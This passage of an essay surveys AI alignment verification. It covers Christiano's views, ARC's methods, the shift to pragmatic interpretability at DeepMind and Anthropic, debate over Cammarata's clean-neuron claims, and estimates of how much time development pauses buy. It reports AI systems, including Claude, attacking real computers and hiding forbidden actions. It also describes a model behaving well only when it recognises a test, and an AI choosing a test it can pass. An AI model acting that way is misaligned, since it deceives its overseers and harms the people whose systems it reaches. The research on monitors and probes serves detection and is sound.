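Christiano agrees that AI will help a great deal, but expects the period when existing methods fail to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most of people's attention. AI may still produce conceptual work that only looks good. Even very competent AI can't always compress a long chain of research into a few weeks by running many copies at once. And people may not understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar area quickly enough to trust it.

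How well this reply works depends on the milestone. If solutions to a problem can be scored automatically, AI agents can work on it as soon as they are good enough, and nobody has to trust them. The comparison with sampling gives such a score for networks small enough to sample, and a proof checker gives one once the specification is fixed. People can leave much of that search until later, but they can't so easily postpone deciding what to score, because an AI that chooses the test could choose one it passes. That favours using scarce human time now on specifications, tests and small checkers. ARC already works partly this way. Its researchers use AI extensively, and it is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

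### An unknown target

Researchers may also develop a verification method for the wrong kind of AI. In reply, Christiano points to a guess in a 2016 essay, written before the transformer existed, that a large neural network with memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning, could reach human-level thinking. Christiano considers this a good description of AI in 2026 and expects AI to change less before it becomes broadly superhuman than it has in the past ten years.

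The essay shows that people could plan alignment research a decade ahead, but verification depends on an architecture's exact operations. Someone who knew in 2016 that attention would matter still would not have known how to bound it. ARC's approach would be less affected by this problem if its methods apply to many kinds of network, but so far it has succeeded mostly with random networks.

Another of Christiano's readers objects to the goal itself on philosophical grounds, and argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. The weights determine what a model computes but not which differences in that computation matter to people, so even with a complete explanation of the model, someone would still have to decide what to ask about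 it.

This is a serious problem for chatbot guards, and it would remain even if every milestone except the first were reached. It hardly affects the braking controller, because people already agree that the car should not hit the obstacle.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Two of the largest interpretability teams have decided that partial tools will be useful sooner. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and could decide whether advanced AI goes well, works on them directly, and measures its progress by experiment.

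Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with a case from Anthropic, whose researchers were testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being watched, so the researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that recognition and observed how the model then behaved. They could do this without fully understanding the network.

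Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning now reveals less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

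These are good reasons, and the second deadline may be too close for a slower programme. Christiano accepts that full understanding is extremely hard and sees why people prefer something more pragmatic. But detecting misalignment does not fix it. If the fixes have stopped working, a developer who finds a dangerous model can only apply more of them or slow down. The partial tools then give more time for research that fewer people are doing.

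Others think the big teams gave up too early. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. The common explanation for the tangling was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

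Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find the original evidence, went back to InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons was known for responding to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

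Cammarata preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many apparent oddities come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

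If this holds up, it would help researchers divide a network into separable parts, because they could draw boundaries around its own neurons instead of using a substitute network. Ladner and Althoff found it hard to bound the mismatch between such a substitute and the original. A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, meaning that each matters on relatively few inputs, and that people can describe them concisely and predict when they fire.

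Other researchers are less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures differ so much largely because the two seem to mean different things by understanding. Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can describe, while ARC wants an account precise enough to predict the network's behaviour from its weights. The label "responds to text about the *Titanic*" may be accurate without limiting what the neuron does on other text. A language model can also have more than a million neurons, so 2 per cent would be over 20,000 unexplained ones. A proof would have to allow for the worst they could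 do together.

Explanations of a network may also be statistical artifacts. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. Tigges and colleagues use comparisons with random directions as a control of this kind.

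A wrong explanation is less likely to pass by accident when it is tested with compact proofs or ARC's estimates, because it normally gives a poor bound or a poor estimate. These methods could therefore be used to check Cammarata's claim. If the neurons in a small language model are clean, someone should be able to use their descriptions to predict the model's error rate on a narrow task, or to prove a better bound than they could without them.

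The pragmatic turn has mixed effects on the effort to verify modules. It draws researchers away from fully explaining small networks, but it also puts more probes and monitors into use, and each of these is a small module that somebody will want to check.

### How much time a slowdown buys

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Anthropic has taken two small steps. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

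Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) make separate calculations for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland's figures are very uncertain medians, and those for waiting periods assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

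| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 months (Lifland) |
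| 60–90-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

In the model, a six-week delay has a net effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock say a waiting period has a limited effect for a similar reason, since researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only a little worse. Their results roughly agree with Lifland's, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent confirmation.

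An engineer could rerun every ACAS Xu proof many times in two or three days, but that much time makes no difference to research. Even 126 days is only about four months, and nobody appears to have met ARC's AlgZoo challenge in its first four months.

The year or two that Amodei hopes for would allow more progress. In the two years after 2024, work on compact proofs moved from handwritten arguments about a single attention step to automatic bounds for one layer of a small model that writes stories. The same amount of progress again would still leave whole language models out of reach. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

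The kind of delay matters as well as its length. Postponing a training run also postpones a model that might have helped with verification. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days after each release would avoid this. As Amodei words the proposal, companies could not use the new model during that time to make future models more capable, but they could use it for safety research. People writing specifications and proofs could then have better AI help than the people building the next model.
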